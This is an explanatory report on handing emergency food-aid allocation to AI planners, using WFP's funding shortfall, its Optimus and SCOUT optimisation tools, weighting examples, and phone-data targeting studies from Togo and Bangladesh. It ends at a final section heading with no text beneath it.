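# Delegating emergency allocation of food and other scarce resources to AI planners, and whether the people in charge accept the plans

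## What is handed over, and who are the principals?

Emergency allocation means dividing food, medicine, shelter or rescue teams when there isn't enough for everyone who needs them. Officials, aid workers and doctors have long done this with surveys, lists and their own judgement, and software now does parts of it. A planner is software that turns data, a goal and limits into a plan for who gets what, when and by what route. Delegation means giving a planner part of the decision, which can range from recommending a plan to acting without approval.

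The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations food-aid agency, works under such a shortage every year, and the shortage is getting worse. As many as 266 million people faced acute hunger in 2025, an estimated 39 million of them at emergency level or worse, according to the agency's November 2026 news release, republished as allAfrica's *World Food Programme Sets Out 2027 Plan to Assist 91 Million People* (2026). WFP plans to help 91 million people in 2027, down from 103 million in 2026, and needs $12.15 billion to do it, according to its own explainer, allAfrica's *4 Things to Know About WFP's 2027 Global Outlook* (2026). Need has not fallen to match. WFP's *Annual performance report for 2025* (2026) gives a higher figure for 2025, 318 million, but it covers 68 countries rather than 47, so the difference is not a sign of improvement.

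The agency does not expect to get the $12.15 billion either. In its draft management plan for 2027–2029, WFP expects to have about $7.6 billion to spend in 2027, enough to reach roughly 80 million people, so somebody has to decide who goes without. Contributions fell by 38 percent in 2025, from $9.8 billion to $6.1 billion. (WFP's *Annual Performance Report 2025* (2026), a set of slides for the agency's governing board, puts the fall at 33 percent because it uses the total of $6.5 billion before year-end accounting adjustments.)

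### Six decisions inside one allocation

That "somebody" is usually several people, because an allocation involves at least six decisions. A principal could delegate any one of them to a planner and keep the rest.

1. Estimating need. How many people in each district are short of food, and how badly? Forecasting software can answer this while officials do everything else.
2. Choosing the goal. Should the food prevent as many deaths as possible, or bring as many people as possible up to a minimum ration? An official could put even this to a language model, an AI system trained on text that answers requests in words.
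3. Setting eligibility. Which households qualify? A model can score households on a register and draw the line.
4. Dividing the stock. With the eligible households known, how many sacks go to each village?
5. Routing. Which warehouse, which road, which day?
6. Hearing complaints. Who listens to the family that got nothing, and can that listener change the result? Software can sort complaints for a human reader, or answer them itself.

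Choosing the goal is the easiest of the six to overlook, since it is often implicit in a budget. In WFP's draft plan for 2027, for example, full assistance would cost $96 per person per year. The plan that fits the expected funding costs $77 per person for 80 million people, with smaller rations or shorter periods of help. At $96 per person, the same money would cover roughly 64 million people, though costs do not scale so neatly. Choosing between partial help for 80 million and full help for 64 million depends on what the food is meant to achieve, which a forecast of need cannot settle. Smaller rations can also leave people without adequate nutrition. In 2025, only 13 percent of WFP's in-kind food rations met its standard for nutritional adequacy.

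The decisions also affect one another. If a planner controls only routes and finds no affordable route to a district, the people there get nothing, no matter how carefully someone else set the eligibility rules. WFP reports that whole districts fell outside its operational reach in 2025. A principal who delegates only logistics may therefore also be delegating part of the decision about who receives aid.

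### How much is handed over

In *A Delegation-Based Cooperative Robotic Framework*, the computer scientists Doherty and Heintz write delegation as Delegate(A, B, task, constraints), where A hands B a task to carry out under the given constraints. A task consists of a goal and possibly a plan for reaching it. They had drones for the emergency services in mind, but the scheme also applies to food. A planner has a great deal of freedom if told to "keep deaths in this province as low as you can this winter with 9,000 tonnes of wheat", which is a goal without a plan, and almost none if told to "take 300 tonnes to the provincial capital by Thursday on the northern road".

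The width of the task is one thing. The point at which a human can say no is another, and here four degrees of delegation are worth keeping apart:

1. Recommend. The planner ranks forty districts by expected hunger. An official reads the ranking and writes the distribution plan herself.
2. Act after approval. The planner drafts the whole plan, down to the sacks for each village, and the orders go to the warehouses once the official has signed.
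3. Act unless vetoed. The planner gives notice on Monday that it will move 500 tonnes of flour from one town to another. The trucks leave on Wednesday unless the official objects.
4. Act without asking, within set limits. Officials agree beforehand that when the forecast height of a river passes a certain mark, the planner sends cash to every registered family on the flood plain, up to a total of $2 million.

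The mark on the river is a trigger, a measured threshold, agreed beforehand, that releases money or goods when it is crossed. Relief agencies already use triggers, which don't need sophisticated AI. WFP's explainer describes disaster financing that is arranged in advance and released when agreed risk thresholds are reached.

Approval and veto differ largely in what happens when an official does not respond. If the planner needs a signature, food is held up whenever the official cannot be reached, but under a veto it goes out unless the official objects. Officials may also have less control in practice than they have on paper. For example, an official with four hundred plans to sign before noon has the authority to approve them but no time to review them.

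The list also does not rank planners by power. A planner that may send one truck around a washed-out bridge without asking anybody has less influence over who eats than one whose recommendation, once an official signs it, sets a province's winter ration.

### The chain of principals in Afghanistan

A principal is a person or body with authority to set the planner's task and to approve, change or stop its plan. A responder carries out the plan in the field. A recipient is anyone whose share the plan decides, including people who get nothing.

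WFP's operation in Afghanistan has all of them. The agency says it needs $944 million there for 2027, and it has already made deep cuts. Carl Skau, its deputy executive director, said in The Straits Times' *UN hopes AI tech can aid the starving as funding collapses*, "We have had to cut off widowed mothers with many children." People made those cuts, and WFP's annual report describes its choices about whom to help first as "real human decisions". If the agency gave an AI planner the job of dividing next winter's food, whose planner would it be?

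Donors have a claim to be principals because they pay. Ten of them supplied 80 percent of WFP's contributions in 2025. The largest, the United States, more than halved its contribution that year, to around $2 billion, according to The Standard's *UN food aid agency gets 800 million grant from US*. Donors also attach conditions. Only 13 percent of the year's contributions were flexible, and donors tied roughly three quarters of their earmarked money to a single activity. A planner has to treat an earmark as a hard limit, so money given for school meals cannot buy flour for a starving neighboring district. Donors are therefore principals over the part of the plan their conditions govern, even if they never see the plan.

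WFP headquarters in Rome divides the flexible money among countries. In 2025 it distributed $469 million in unearmarked funds, including $46.6 million to Afghanistan and $88.6 million to South Sudan. It also advanced Afghanistan $35 million from an emergency account to meet severe winter hunger. An Executive Board of governments oversees headquarters. The board's bureau in November 2025 included representatives of Canada, Germany, Colombia, Brazil and Kenya, according to WFP's *Decisions and recommendations of the 2025 second regular session* (2025). Donor states therefore also help govern the agency they fund.

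The country office decides how many people to help, for how long and with how large a ration. It is the principal closest to the planner and the most likely to sign the plan. Matthew Hollingworth, an assistant executive director of WFP, told journalists that the agency's teams face "very difficult decisions on the ground" and are leaving people behind (Global Issues, *WFP plans to assist 91 million in 2027 as hunger crisis deepens*, 2026).

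The host government is an awkward case. In Afghanistan it is the Taliban, whom most states do not recognize as the government. Any host government can hold up a convoy or refuse a permit, and WFP counts administrative impediments and restrictions on movement among its main obstacles in 2025. A planner cannot settle whether a government that can stop a plan also has the authority to do so, because that is a question of law and politics. Where relations are good, the host government helps to shape the task from the start. When WFP's Board adopted a $2.1 billion plan for Ukraine, the prime minister listed its contents as humanitarian aid, support for civilians, mine clearance and help for agricultural exports, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN WFP Executive Board adopts 2025-2027 interim plan for Ukraine*. A government can have good reasons to want exports, but promoting them is a different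 goal from feeding the hungriest first.

The principals want different things, but the planner needs a single objective, a quantity to maximise or minimise. A donor may want its money to go to the programme it chose. Headquarters wants freedom to move money towards the worst hunger, which is why WFP keeps asking for flexible funds. The country office has to deal with the villages it drops from aid. If nobody resolves these conflicts before the planner runs, whoever writes the objective resolves them, perhaps without noticing.

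Responders are not usually principals, but the plan depends on them. They include the agency's local staff, its partner organisations, and the drivers and warehouse workers. Attacks killed 334 aid workers in 2025, most of them national staff. A driver who thinks a road is mined can refuse to take it, even if the country office has signed the plan. Acceptance therefore means letting a plan go ahead, whether by approving it, obeying it or not resisting it. Approval is narrower because it covers only a principal's formal authorisation of the plan. Both differ from legitimacy, which is the right to decide for others.

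Recipients can accept a plan by queueing quietly or resist it by blocking the trucks, but they can seldom approve or change one, because they do not pay for the food, do not appoint the people who divide it, and can rarely switch to another agency. Doherty and Heintz's formula includes the one who delegates, the one who receives the task, the task and the constraints, but not the people the food is meant for. Their interests count only if somebody writes them into the goal or the constraints. WFP lists accountability to affected people among its priorities, which gives recipients a claim to a hearing but no power to stop the plan.

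### What WFP hands to AI today

By its own account, WFP uses AI mostly for estimating need, checking lists and moving goods. In *Does artificial intelligence hold the key to ending hunger?*, an article for the agency, Beltrami and Anthem describe software that assesses storm damage from drone images, finds duplicate entries in distribution lists, and suggests where to buy food and how to send it. For 2027, the agency plans to use more AI in demand forecasting and scenario planning. Its stated principle is that "AI should not replace the human element", and that staff must understand why a system produced a result before they rely on it. This principle does not specify which decisions AI may not make.

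Removing duplicate records is a form of data cleaning, but it can also decide who is eligible for aid. Mukherjee (2026), in *AI is an accelerator, not replacement for humans*, interviewed Magan Naidoo, WFP's chief data officer, who explained that the system matches photographs of beneficiaries to find and remove duplicates. If the software mistakes a woman for her sister, she could lose her eligibility. Naidoo spoke of "human augmentation, not human replacement", but he was referring to software that drafts press releases, which human experts then review. It is unclear from the interview whether a person checks each photo match before a name is removed from the list.

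### The case for delegating, and the case against

The arguments for delegation are speed, scale and consistency. Beltrami and Anthem report that analysts working by hand can assess up to 2,000 buildings a day, while software gets through tens of thousands in a few hours. After Hurricane Fiona struck the Caribbean in 2022, WFP had its damage map within hours instead of up to three weeks. The agency also holds millions of records, and Naidoo says the human teams who comb through them are slow, costly and still make mistakes. A planner can apply the same rule to every household in a country, whereas village committees will each apply their own, and some members may favour their relatives.

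Supporters also hope for savings. Naidoo has suggested that AI could improve WFP's operational efficiency and the accuracy of its predictions by as much as 30 to 50 percent. Measured gains so far are much smaller. WFP credits its supply-chain planning tools with $11.8 million in efficiency gains in 2025, about 0.25 percent of the $4.6 billion shortfall it expects for 2027. The agency projects that the gains would double if it used the tools worldwide. Better planning may well be worthwhile, but WFP would still have to choose whom to leave out.

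Critics of delegation and WFP's own writers both worry about error. A system can exclude people who need help because they resemble people who don't. This is called an exclusion error, and in a famine it can kill. Incomplete data can also deepen existing inequalities. Consistency is a disadvantage here, because a mistake in one rule affects every village the rule covers.

A separate complaint is that people lose a way to contest decisions, and this would hold even if the planner made fewer mistakes than people do. A family turned away by a village committee knows whom to argue with, but a family turned away because of a score has nobody to persuade if the clerk at the distribution point can neither explain the score nor change it.

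The remaining objection is that a single planner concentrates power. Two hundred committees spread the decision among perhaps a thousand people, whereas with one planner, whoever sets the objective and the limits controls it. Other people in the agency could act as a check if they understood the system well enough to challenge it. But only about 3.5 percent of humanitarian staff have expert-level knowledge of AI, according to Mukherjee's report, and some staff already experiment with AI tools outside any institutional safeguards. An aid worker who asks a chatbot which villages to drop has delegated part of the allocation without any principal's agreement.

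## How does a planner decide who gets food?

With a planner of the kind WFP uses, people make most of the choices that determine who eats before the planner computes a plan. The planner turns data on who is hungry and where food is into a forecast of need. People give it an objective and constraints, which are conditions every plan must meet, such as a budget or the capacity of a port. The planner then computes the plan that scores best on the objective while meeting every constraint, and people review the result.

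### Data and the forecast of need

The data start with lists of people, which WFP's software searches for duplicates. According to WFP's *Every meal counts*, a staff member checks each suspected pair and makes the final decision. The agency says this saved more than $431,000 in a six-month pilot in Mali. (Some agencies also use models to pick which households qualify, which raises problems of its own.)

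A list of registered people doesn't show how hungry a district is or will be in three months. WFP tracks hunger with HungerMap Live, a public map launched in 2020. Ong's *WFP HungerMap LIVE* explains that in the first version, call centres rang households every day to ask about food. Where surveys were scarce, a model trained on 14 years of data from 63 countries estimated current hunger from rainfall, vegetation, night-time lights, conflict and market prices. Version 2.0 came out in April 2026. WFP says it covers more than 50 countries and forecasts need in 16 of the worst affected, with modelling support from Google. The agency also says its own data collection shrank by 25 percent in a year, so the new forecasts draw on less data.

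In Somalia, WFP staff used the map to identify Burhakaba, a district northwest of Mogadishu, and then gave food to 48,000 people there and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children, according to allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026). This is the agency's own account of one success, and it doesn't include how many districts the map missed or flagged wrongly. WFP reaches only one in ten Somalis in need, so even with a perfect forecast it would still have to make most of the decisions about who gets food.

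The evidence on what forecasts can do is better. In *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) used monthly data on 80 countries from 2007 to 2024 to build models that forecast which districts would be in food crisis or worse three, six and nine months ahead. They defined crisis as phase 3 on the five-phase scale common among relief agencies, where phase 5 is famine. The models beat the assumption that every district would stay as it was. But when the researchers withheld earlier assessments, the models were poor at forecasting emergencies (phase 4 or worse) and which districts would slide into crisis, because both are rare in the data. The models also did far better in Yemen and South Sudan, where crises are common, than in Nigeria, even though Nigeria had more than 11,000 test cases. So the forecasts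 are least reliable for the sudden deterioration that an emergency planner most needs to catch, though they work well where an experienced official could have guessed the answer.

### Three districts and one budget

Suppose the forecast is finished and an official has 6,000 units of money to spend. District A has 4,000 hungry people, and a ration costs 1 unit to deliver there. District B has 3,000, at 1.5 units a ration. District C is remote. It has 2,000 people, a ration costs 3 units, and its hunger is the worst of the three. Feeding everybody would take 14,500 units. Here is what different rules do with the 6,000:

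| Rule | Fed in A | Fed in B | Fed in C | Total fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed the most people | 4,000 | 1,333 | 0 | 5,333 |
| Serve the worst-off first | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Cover the same share everywhere (41%) | 1,655 | 1,241 | 828 | 3,724 |

All three rows use the same forecast, costs and budget, and an official could defend any of the plans. Feeding the most people treats each ration as equally valuable wherever it goes. Serving the worst-off first makes sense if people in C will die without food while people in A will go hungry but survive. Equal coverage is the easiest to explain to three district governors, though it leaves most people in every district unfed.

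An official can express these priorities by giving each district a weight. The planner multiplies each district's rations by its weight and chooses the plan with the highest total. If all three weights are 1, it feeds as many people as possible. If the official raises C's weight to 2.9 and leaves A and B at 1, A still gets all 4,000 of its rations, and the leftover money buys 667 for C. At 3.1, C gets 2,000 and A gets none.

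The jump comes from dividing each district's weight by the cost of a ration there. One unit of money buys a full ration in A, which scores 1, but only a third of a ration in C, which scores 0.97 when C's weight is 2.9 and 1.03 when it is 3.1. Money goes to the district with the higher score until everyone there has a ration, then to the next. When C's weight is exactly 3, the two districts tie and any split of the money between them is equally good, so the software returns one of those plans for reasons unrelated to the people in A or C.

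This is troubling because nobody can measure the right weight to within a few percent. If the official weights each district by the number of deaths a ration prevents there, the fate of 4,000 people in A depends on whether a ration in C prevents 2.9 or 3.1 times as many deaths as one in A. A forecast that sorts districts into five phases is much too coarse to distinguish between those ratios.

A constraint can make the jump smaller, such as a rule that at least a quarter of the people in each district get a ration. Under this rule, with C's weight at 2.9, the planner feeds 3,375 people in A, 750 in B and 500 in C. At 3.1, it feeds 1,000, 750 and 1,292. The swing is still large, but no district drops to zero. The software can also compute how much the rule lowers the total. With equal weights, the most people the planner can feed falls from 5,333 to 4,625. An official can then decide whether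 guaranteeing each district something is worth feeding 708 fewer people.

### Optimus

WFP's best-documented planner is Optimus, a web application that works out what food to buy, where to buy it, how to move it and what to put in each ration. *The Nutritious Supply Chain* (Peters, Silva and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest account of it. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for WFP, so the results are largely the agency's report on its own tool.

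Optimus uses linear optimisation, the method behind the three-district example. "Linear" means that everything grows in proportion: twice as much flour costs twice as much to move and supplies twice the protein. Software can solve problems of this form with thousands of variables. (A few variables in Optimus are yes-or-no switches, for example whether to buy from a given supplier in a given month, and these make it a mixed-integer model.) Stripped to its core, the problem is:

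minimise Σ cost × F, subject to Σₖ nutvalₖₗ × Rₖ ≥ nutreqₗ for every nutrient l

F is the tonnes of a food moved along one leg of the journey in one month, and cost is the price per tonne of that leg, including the purchase at the start. Rₖ is the grams of food k in a person's daily ration, nutvalₖₗ is the amount of nutrient l in a gram of that food, and nutreqₗ is the amount of that nutrient a person needs each day. The second half of the line adds up, for example, the iron in the rice, lentils and oil, and requires the total to meet the person's daily need. Peters and colleagues tracked 11 nutrients. For energy, 400 grams of rice supply 1,440 of the required 2,100 kilocalories, and other foods have to supply the rest.

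Another constraint is that the food arriving at a delivery point must equal the number of people there times the number of days times the daily ration. If 10,000 people are to eat 400 grams of rice a day for 30 days, 120 tonnes have to arrive. Other constraints limit how much each supplier can sell, each road can carry and each port can handle. The plan must also account for all the food that enters a warehouse, which either leaves or stays in stock.

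Choosing the ration and the route together can change which food is the best value. In Nigeria, wheat cost WFP an average of $0.24 a kilogram and sorghum $0.36, so a nutritionist comparing only purchase prices would pick wheat. But with transport and all other costs included, the two cost about the same to deliver, and sorghum was the better value across all the nutrients.

Without further constraints, the model also produced rations nobody would eat, such as half a kilogram of peas or 200 millilitres of oil a day. The team interviewed nutritionists and turned their unwritten rules into constraints, such as 250 to 500 grams of cereals and 15 to 40 grams of oil. These constraints reflect what experts think recipients will eat. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) instead proposes learning what is acceptable from recipients' opinions, and tests this on a simplified version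 of the model for Syria. The test used simulated opinions, so it shows that the method can run but provides little evidence about what Syrians like.

#### Who is already on the list

Optimus's most important assumption about who gets food is that every person on its list gets a ration, and that everybody of the same type, such as refugees or nursing mothers, gets the same one. Peters and colleagues defend this on ethical grounds, since a model that could drop people would drop those who are expensive to reach, starting with District C. The assumption also keeps the model linear. If both the number of people and the size of the ration could vary, the model would have to multiply one unknown by another.

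So whoever writes the list of recipients decides who is left out, before Optimus makes a plan. Peters and colleagues report that when money falls short, WFP typically prefers giving everyone on the list a poorer ration to giving fewer people a full one. In the three districts, that would give all 9,000 people 41 percent of a ration, or about 870 kilocalories a day, assuming that costs shrink with the ration. But the standard rules in Optimus allow an energy shortfall of at most 10 percent, so with those rules switched on, no plan is possible unless an official shortens the list or loosens the rule.

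In Yemen, analysts gave managers a grid of options to choose from, with costs calculated by the software. The existing ration would feed 4 million people for $55 million a month. Feeding 5 million would cost $70 million, or $55 million with a ration that supplied 80 percent of energy needs and scored 90 percent on nutrients overall. The nutrient score can mislead because it is a plain average over eleven nutrients. A ration with no vitamin C could still score 91 percent if it covered the other ten.

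#### What it saved

The clearest result comes from Iraq, where WFP's country office asked for a cheaper family parcel in late 2015. The old parcel supplied 1,844 kilocalories a day and cost $13.13 per person per month. After hundreds of runs, the office adopted one that supplied 1,841 kilocalories and covered the same nutrients for $11.54. The 12 percent cut was worth $1.3 million a month with 800,000 people on the list, and more than $25 million over 2016 and 2017. All of the savings came from changing the food, since the analysts found no significant savings in the routes. Peters and colleagues also report positive feedback from recipients. The cost comparison is fair if WFP would otherwise have kept the old parcel.

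Larger published savings totals cover different things. In Devex's *How the World Food Programme is using AI*, an interview with WFP, the agency credits Optimus with $50 million in savings across 20 countries. INFORMS's *Towards Zero Hunger with Analytics* reports $150 million in savings from all of WFP's planning and data tools combined. More than $100 million of that came from South Sudan, where planners redesigned the transport network, made better use of the rivers and needed fewer airdrops.

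#### Review

Before computing a new plan, analysts enter the current one and check that the model's costs match the office's budget. A mismatch often exposes a cost that nobody had modelled. They then compute a plan with few restrictions and show it to local staff, who explain why it wouldn't work. Each objection becomes a constraint for the next run. Some objections have nothing to do with cost, such as that recipients don't know how to cook sorghum. In Yemen, managers asked the analysts to keep the same foods and change only the amounts, and the analysts matched each family's ration to standard package sizes to speed up distribution in a war zone.

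Reviewers also have to catch plans that are best only if the forecasts are right. During the 2016 drought in southern Africa, the cheapest plan at current prices was to buy about 30 percent of the food on distant international markets. If prices in the region rose by 10 percent, the best share became 40 percent, and if they doubled, it became 78 percent. An office that kept to the original plan could have overpaid by $700,000 a month. Methods exist for finding plans that work well across many possible prices, but WFP put them on hold because decision-makers found the results hard to understand and therefore hard to check.

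### SCOUT

Optimus plans a country's operation. SCOUT, a newer WFP tool, plans where and when to buy food for whole regions and where to store it before it reaches the countries that need it. It accounts for prices, transport costs, delivery times and access restrictions, and WFP has used it across much of sub-Saharan Africa. SCOUT does not plan for individual villages or families, but its plans still affect them, because food stored in the wrong port can arrive after the hungry season.

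WFP says SCOUT cuts emergency supply planning from two weeks to one day, and that quick replanning in 2023 spared 270,000 people a month-long interruption in nutrition support. It also reports saving $2 million in 2024, from replanning a single commodity in West Africa, and $4.2 million in 2025, for a total of $6.2 million. The agency's project page gives the period for these savings as two years, while the WFP Innovation Accelerator's *2025 Highlights* gives it as 18 months. Both also give a figure of $25 million a year, which is a projection for worldwide use. The reported savings are the difference between what WFP paid and what it estimates it would have paid under another plan, and no outside auditor's estimate accompanies them.

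### Hunger with food in the market

Both tools largely treat the problem as getting tonnes of food to people at the lowest cost. *Poverty and Famines* (1981), by the economist Amartya Sen, gives the classic reason to think this can miss the cause of a famine. Sen estimated that the Bengal famine of 1943 killed about three million people. By his figures, the food supply that year was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had driven up the price of rice, and farm labourers' wages had not kept pace, so they could not afford the rice that was for sale.

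Sen said they had lost their entitlement, meaning all the food a person can lawfully obtain by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it from others. A farmer who eats her own crop loses her entitlement when the harvest fails. A labourer can lose his when the price of rice doubles or he loses his job, even if the harvest is normal. Sen did not claim that shortages never matter. Critics, including the economist Peter Bowbrick, have argued that the shortage in Bengal was real and that Sen's crop figures were unreliable. But his general point holds either way, because a province's total food supply does not show who there can afford to eat.

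A planner that counted only tonnes would mark a district with full granaries as safe even if people there couldn't afford the food. It would also miss price rises between harvests, when prices can double in a few months. In Sudan, sorghum prices more than doubled in the year to August 2026, mainly because of the war and more expensive fuel, according to The National's *UN warns of worsening hunger in Middle East due to conflict* (2026). A labourer whose wage hadn't changed could buy less than half as much sorghum as a year before. War can also reduce the supply, and the price alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

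WFP's forecasts do include market prices, but prices are hard to use well. In the study by Machefer and colleagues, the level of local food prices was the most useful predictor of a crisis, but when the researchers estimated causes, they found that this level had no detectable effect three months later. Sudden price spikes raised the probability of a crisis by about 1 percentage point. Outbreaks of conflict raised it by 1.7 or 4.9 points, depending on the dataset, even though these outbreaks were among the least useful signals for forecasting. A planner could therefore forecast a crisis correctly from high prices and still choose the wrong remedy.

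When people lack money rather than food, a planner can send money. The original Optimus could send food, or vouchers for fixed amounts of particular foods. Peters and colleagues later added cash and more flexible vouchers, and tested the extension on data from Mali. The cost fell from $20.22 to $17.65 per person per month, with about half the recipients getting cash or the flexible vouchers. Those recipients' purchases covered 73 percent of the nutrients they needed on average, against 100 percent for people who got food, so part of the saving reflects poorer nutrition. Cash also doesn't help where the shops are empty, and it can raise prices for everyone else.

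Where the shops are full, giving people cash instead of food can change the plan completely. Suppose the markets in district C have grain that people there cannot afford, so that cash would provide a ration for 1.2 units instead of 3. Serving the worst-off first would then take 2,400 units for all 2,000 people in C, and the remaining 3,600 units would feed 3,600 people in A. This plan would feed 5,600 people, compared with 5,667 under the plan that feeds the most. The choice between C and A was hard mostly because of the cost of trucking food to C, and a planner that can only send trucks could not avoid that cost.

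## Do models find the hungry better than people do?

Optimus gives a ration to everyone on its list, so somebody has to write the list first. Models can help. In studies from Togo and Bangladesh, models trained on phone records mostly found poor people somewhat better than maps of poor areas or village meetings did, but worse than a recent household survey. The models are much worse at finding hungry people, because phone records predict hunger badly.

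### How a name gets on the list

Agencies choose households in four main ways, and often combine them.

The simplest way to target aid is by area. An agency picks the poorest districts and helps everyone there, which is quick but misses poor people who live elsewhere. If there is no recent census, a model can estimate each area's wealth from satellite images.

Officials in poor countries rarely know what a household earns, so they use a proxy means test, which scores the household on things an interviewer can see or check, such as the roof, the number of children and whether there is a fridge. They fit the scoring formula to a smaller survey that measured consumption (the value of everything a household eats and uses), then apply it to everyone else's answers.

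In community choice, residents meet and rank their neighbours. Favouritism is a risk, but residents may know who lost a husband last month, and no formula includes that information.

Phone-based selection works much like a proxy means test but uses different data. Phone companies record who called whom, when, for how long and near which mast. Researchers survey a sample of subscribers, train a model to predict poverty from phone use, then score the other subscribers without visiting them.

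### Two kinds of error

Suppose a town has 1,000 households, 300 of them hungry, and an agency has food for 300. These invented counts show how one selection rule might do:

| | Hungry | Not hungry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Not selected | 120 | 580 | 700 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The exclusion error rate is the share of hungry households that the rule leaves out, here 120 of 300, or 40 percent. The inclusion error rate is the share of selected households that are not hungry, also 120 of 300. The two rates match only because the number of rations equals the number of hungry households. With 450 rations, the agency might reach 240 hungry households and 210 others, so the exclusion error rate would fall to 20 percent and the inclusion error rate would rise to 47 percent.

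The rule classified 76 percent of households correctly, which sounds better than saying it missed 40 percent of the hungry. A lottery for the 300 rations would have missed about 70 percent of the hungry, so any method has to do better than that.

### Togo's phone model

Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, locked down soon after its first COVID-19 cases in March 2020, and many people had to stop working. In April the government launched Novissi, a programme that sent cash to people's phones. The government had no register of households' incomes or possessions, but it had a voter roll that listed occupations, so it began by paying roughly half a million informal workers in and around the capital.

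Later that year the government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to reach the rural poor. They used satellite estimates of wealth to choose the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, and had enough money for 29 percent of the people who registered there. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped select both the cantons and the recipients, as they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They ranked individuals with a model trained on a September 2020 phone survey of 8,915 subscribers and about a thousand measures of how each one used the phone, including night-time calls and the regions they called from.

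The phone survey could not feasibly measure consumption, so the yardstick for who was "truly poor" was a proxy means test with 12 questions. In a national survey, that test explained about 48 percent of the variation in consumption. The rural results therefore show how well the phone model matched another estimate of poverty. The researchers also simulated a national programme, using an in-person survey from 2018–2019 that did measure consumption. The table gives the share of the poorest 29 percent that each method missed:

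| Method | Rural Novissi | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers first (the original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest cantons, from satellite estimates | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger units), from a survey | 61% | 55% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Index of possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Proxy means test | not tested | 37% |

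According to the paper's summary, the phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 percent compared with the geographic options the government had considered. These are relative changes; in percentage points, the reduction ranges from 2 (against targeting by canton nationally) to 14 (against targeting by canton in the rural programme). Compared with methods that need a full register of households, which Togo didn't have, the phone model's exclusion errors were 9 to 35 percent higher, or 4 to 13 points. One of those methods, the proxy means test, had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers fitted and tested it on the same survey.

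The government never considered the farm-worker rule, although the data to design it existed in 2020. The rule slightly outperformed the phone model nationally and came within six points of it in the rural programme, without using phone records. Aiken and colleagues treat it as the best an occupation rule could do, and people might start claiming to be farmers once they learned of it. Even so, officials should try a rule this simple before commissioning a model.

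#### People the model never scored

The 53 percent applies only to phone users. In the 2018–2019 survey, 71 percent of rural men owned a phone but only 33 percent of rural women did, though ownership had probably risen by the time of the programme. The researchers found that the model was no more likely to wrongly reject women than men, but a woman without a phone could not be paid, whatever her score.

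Registration excluded even more people. About 40 percent of voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and 72 percent of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average, so fewer than three in ten voters in those areas registered. The model then missed 39 percent of the poor people who did register. Making registration easier might have reached more poor people than improving the model.

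### Bangladesh

Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) tested community choice, which the Togo study did not, in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*. They believe it is the first direct comparison of all three household-level methods. They measured consumption in 5,006 households in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh, and checked what share of the poorest 21 percent each method found. The proxy means test found 52 percent, the phone model 32 percent, community meetings 26 percent and an area map 24 percent. A lottery would have found 21 percent.

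The community result is open to another reading. The organisers asked residents to pick the households with the lowest "socioeconomic status", and residents chose more widows and widowers than the formulas did. If a widow has enough to eat this month but nobody to turn to next month, the consumption yardstick counts her selection as a mistake, and her neighbours may have been right. (Whether people prefer one method to another is a separate matter, on which trials in Indonesia and Niger disagree.)

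The winning proxy means test was itself a machine-learning model, fitted to 45 facts that interviewers had collected, so people didn't beat models in this contest either. The test's advantage came from the household visit. It was also close to a best case for proxy means tests. Earlier research cited in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) found that basic versions in nine African countries missed 72 percent of the poor on average, and that 37 percent of the households they selected weren't poor. The 2025 paper itself describes the gains from more flexible machine learning as often modest.

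The evidence is mixed on whether combining methods improves accuracy. Adding phone records to survey data helped in Afghanistan, according to the review *Poverty Mapping* (2026), but generally did not in Bangladesh.

### Old models, new countries and sudden hunger

Models that predict poverty from phone records become less accurate as they age. In Togo, when the model and phone records were about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were truly poor fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, nearly as much as the model had gained over geographic targeting. A fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019. Proxy means tests also lose accuracy over time. *Moving targets*, by Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, examined them with surveys from six countries and, according to the Bangladesh paper, estimated an average loss of 9 percentage points of accuracy a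 year.

The models also need new survey data for each country. Blumenstock (2018) found in *Estimating Economic Characteristics with Phone Data* that the same method worked in Rwanda and Afghanistan, but that a model trained in one country could not estimate wealth in another. Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) trained separate models for four countries in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* and found that accuracy rose quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 people surveyed, then more slowly. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was 0.59 in Togo, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire, 0.42 in Malawi and 0.20 in Afghanistan. The Afghan sample was small and came from rural households in one province, which makes people harder to tell apart by wealth.

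The correlation for food security matters more for food aid, and it ranged from 0.04 to 0.17. A model that is fairly good at finding people who have been poor for years can be almost useless at finding people who are short of food now. World Bank researchers describe a similar failure in models that estimate poverty from housing, possessions and education. A shock can sharply reduce a family's welfare without changing its housing or education, so the model predicts no change. A more sophisticated algorithm can't fix this, because the data don't reflect the drop in welfare.

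Satellite maps share some of these limits. In earlier work with Rolf, Aiken and Blumenstock found that much of the maps' accuracy comes from distinguishing towns from countryside, and that accuracy drops substantially within either one. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) tests phone and satellite maps by how many of the poorest areas they identify. This test is useful for deciding where to send a team, but it doesn't show which households the team should help.

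### Did better selection leave anyone better off?

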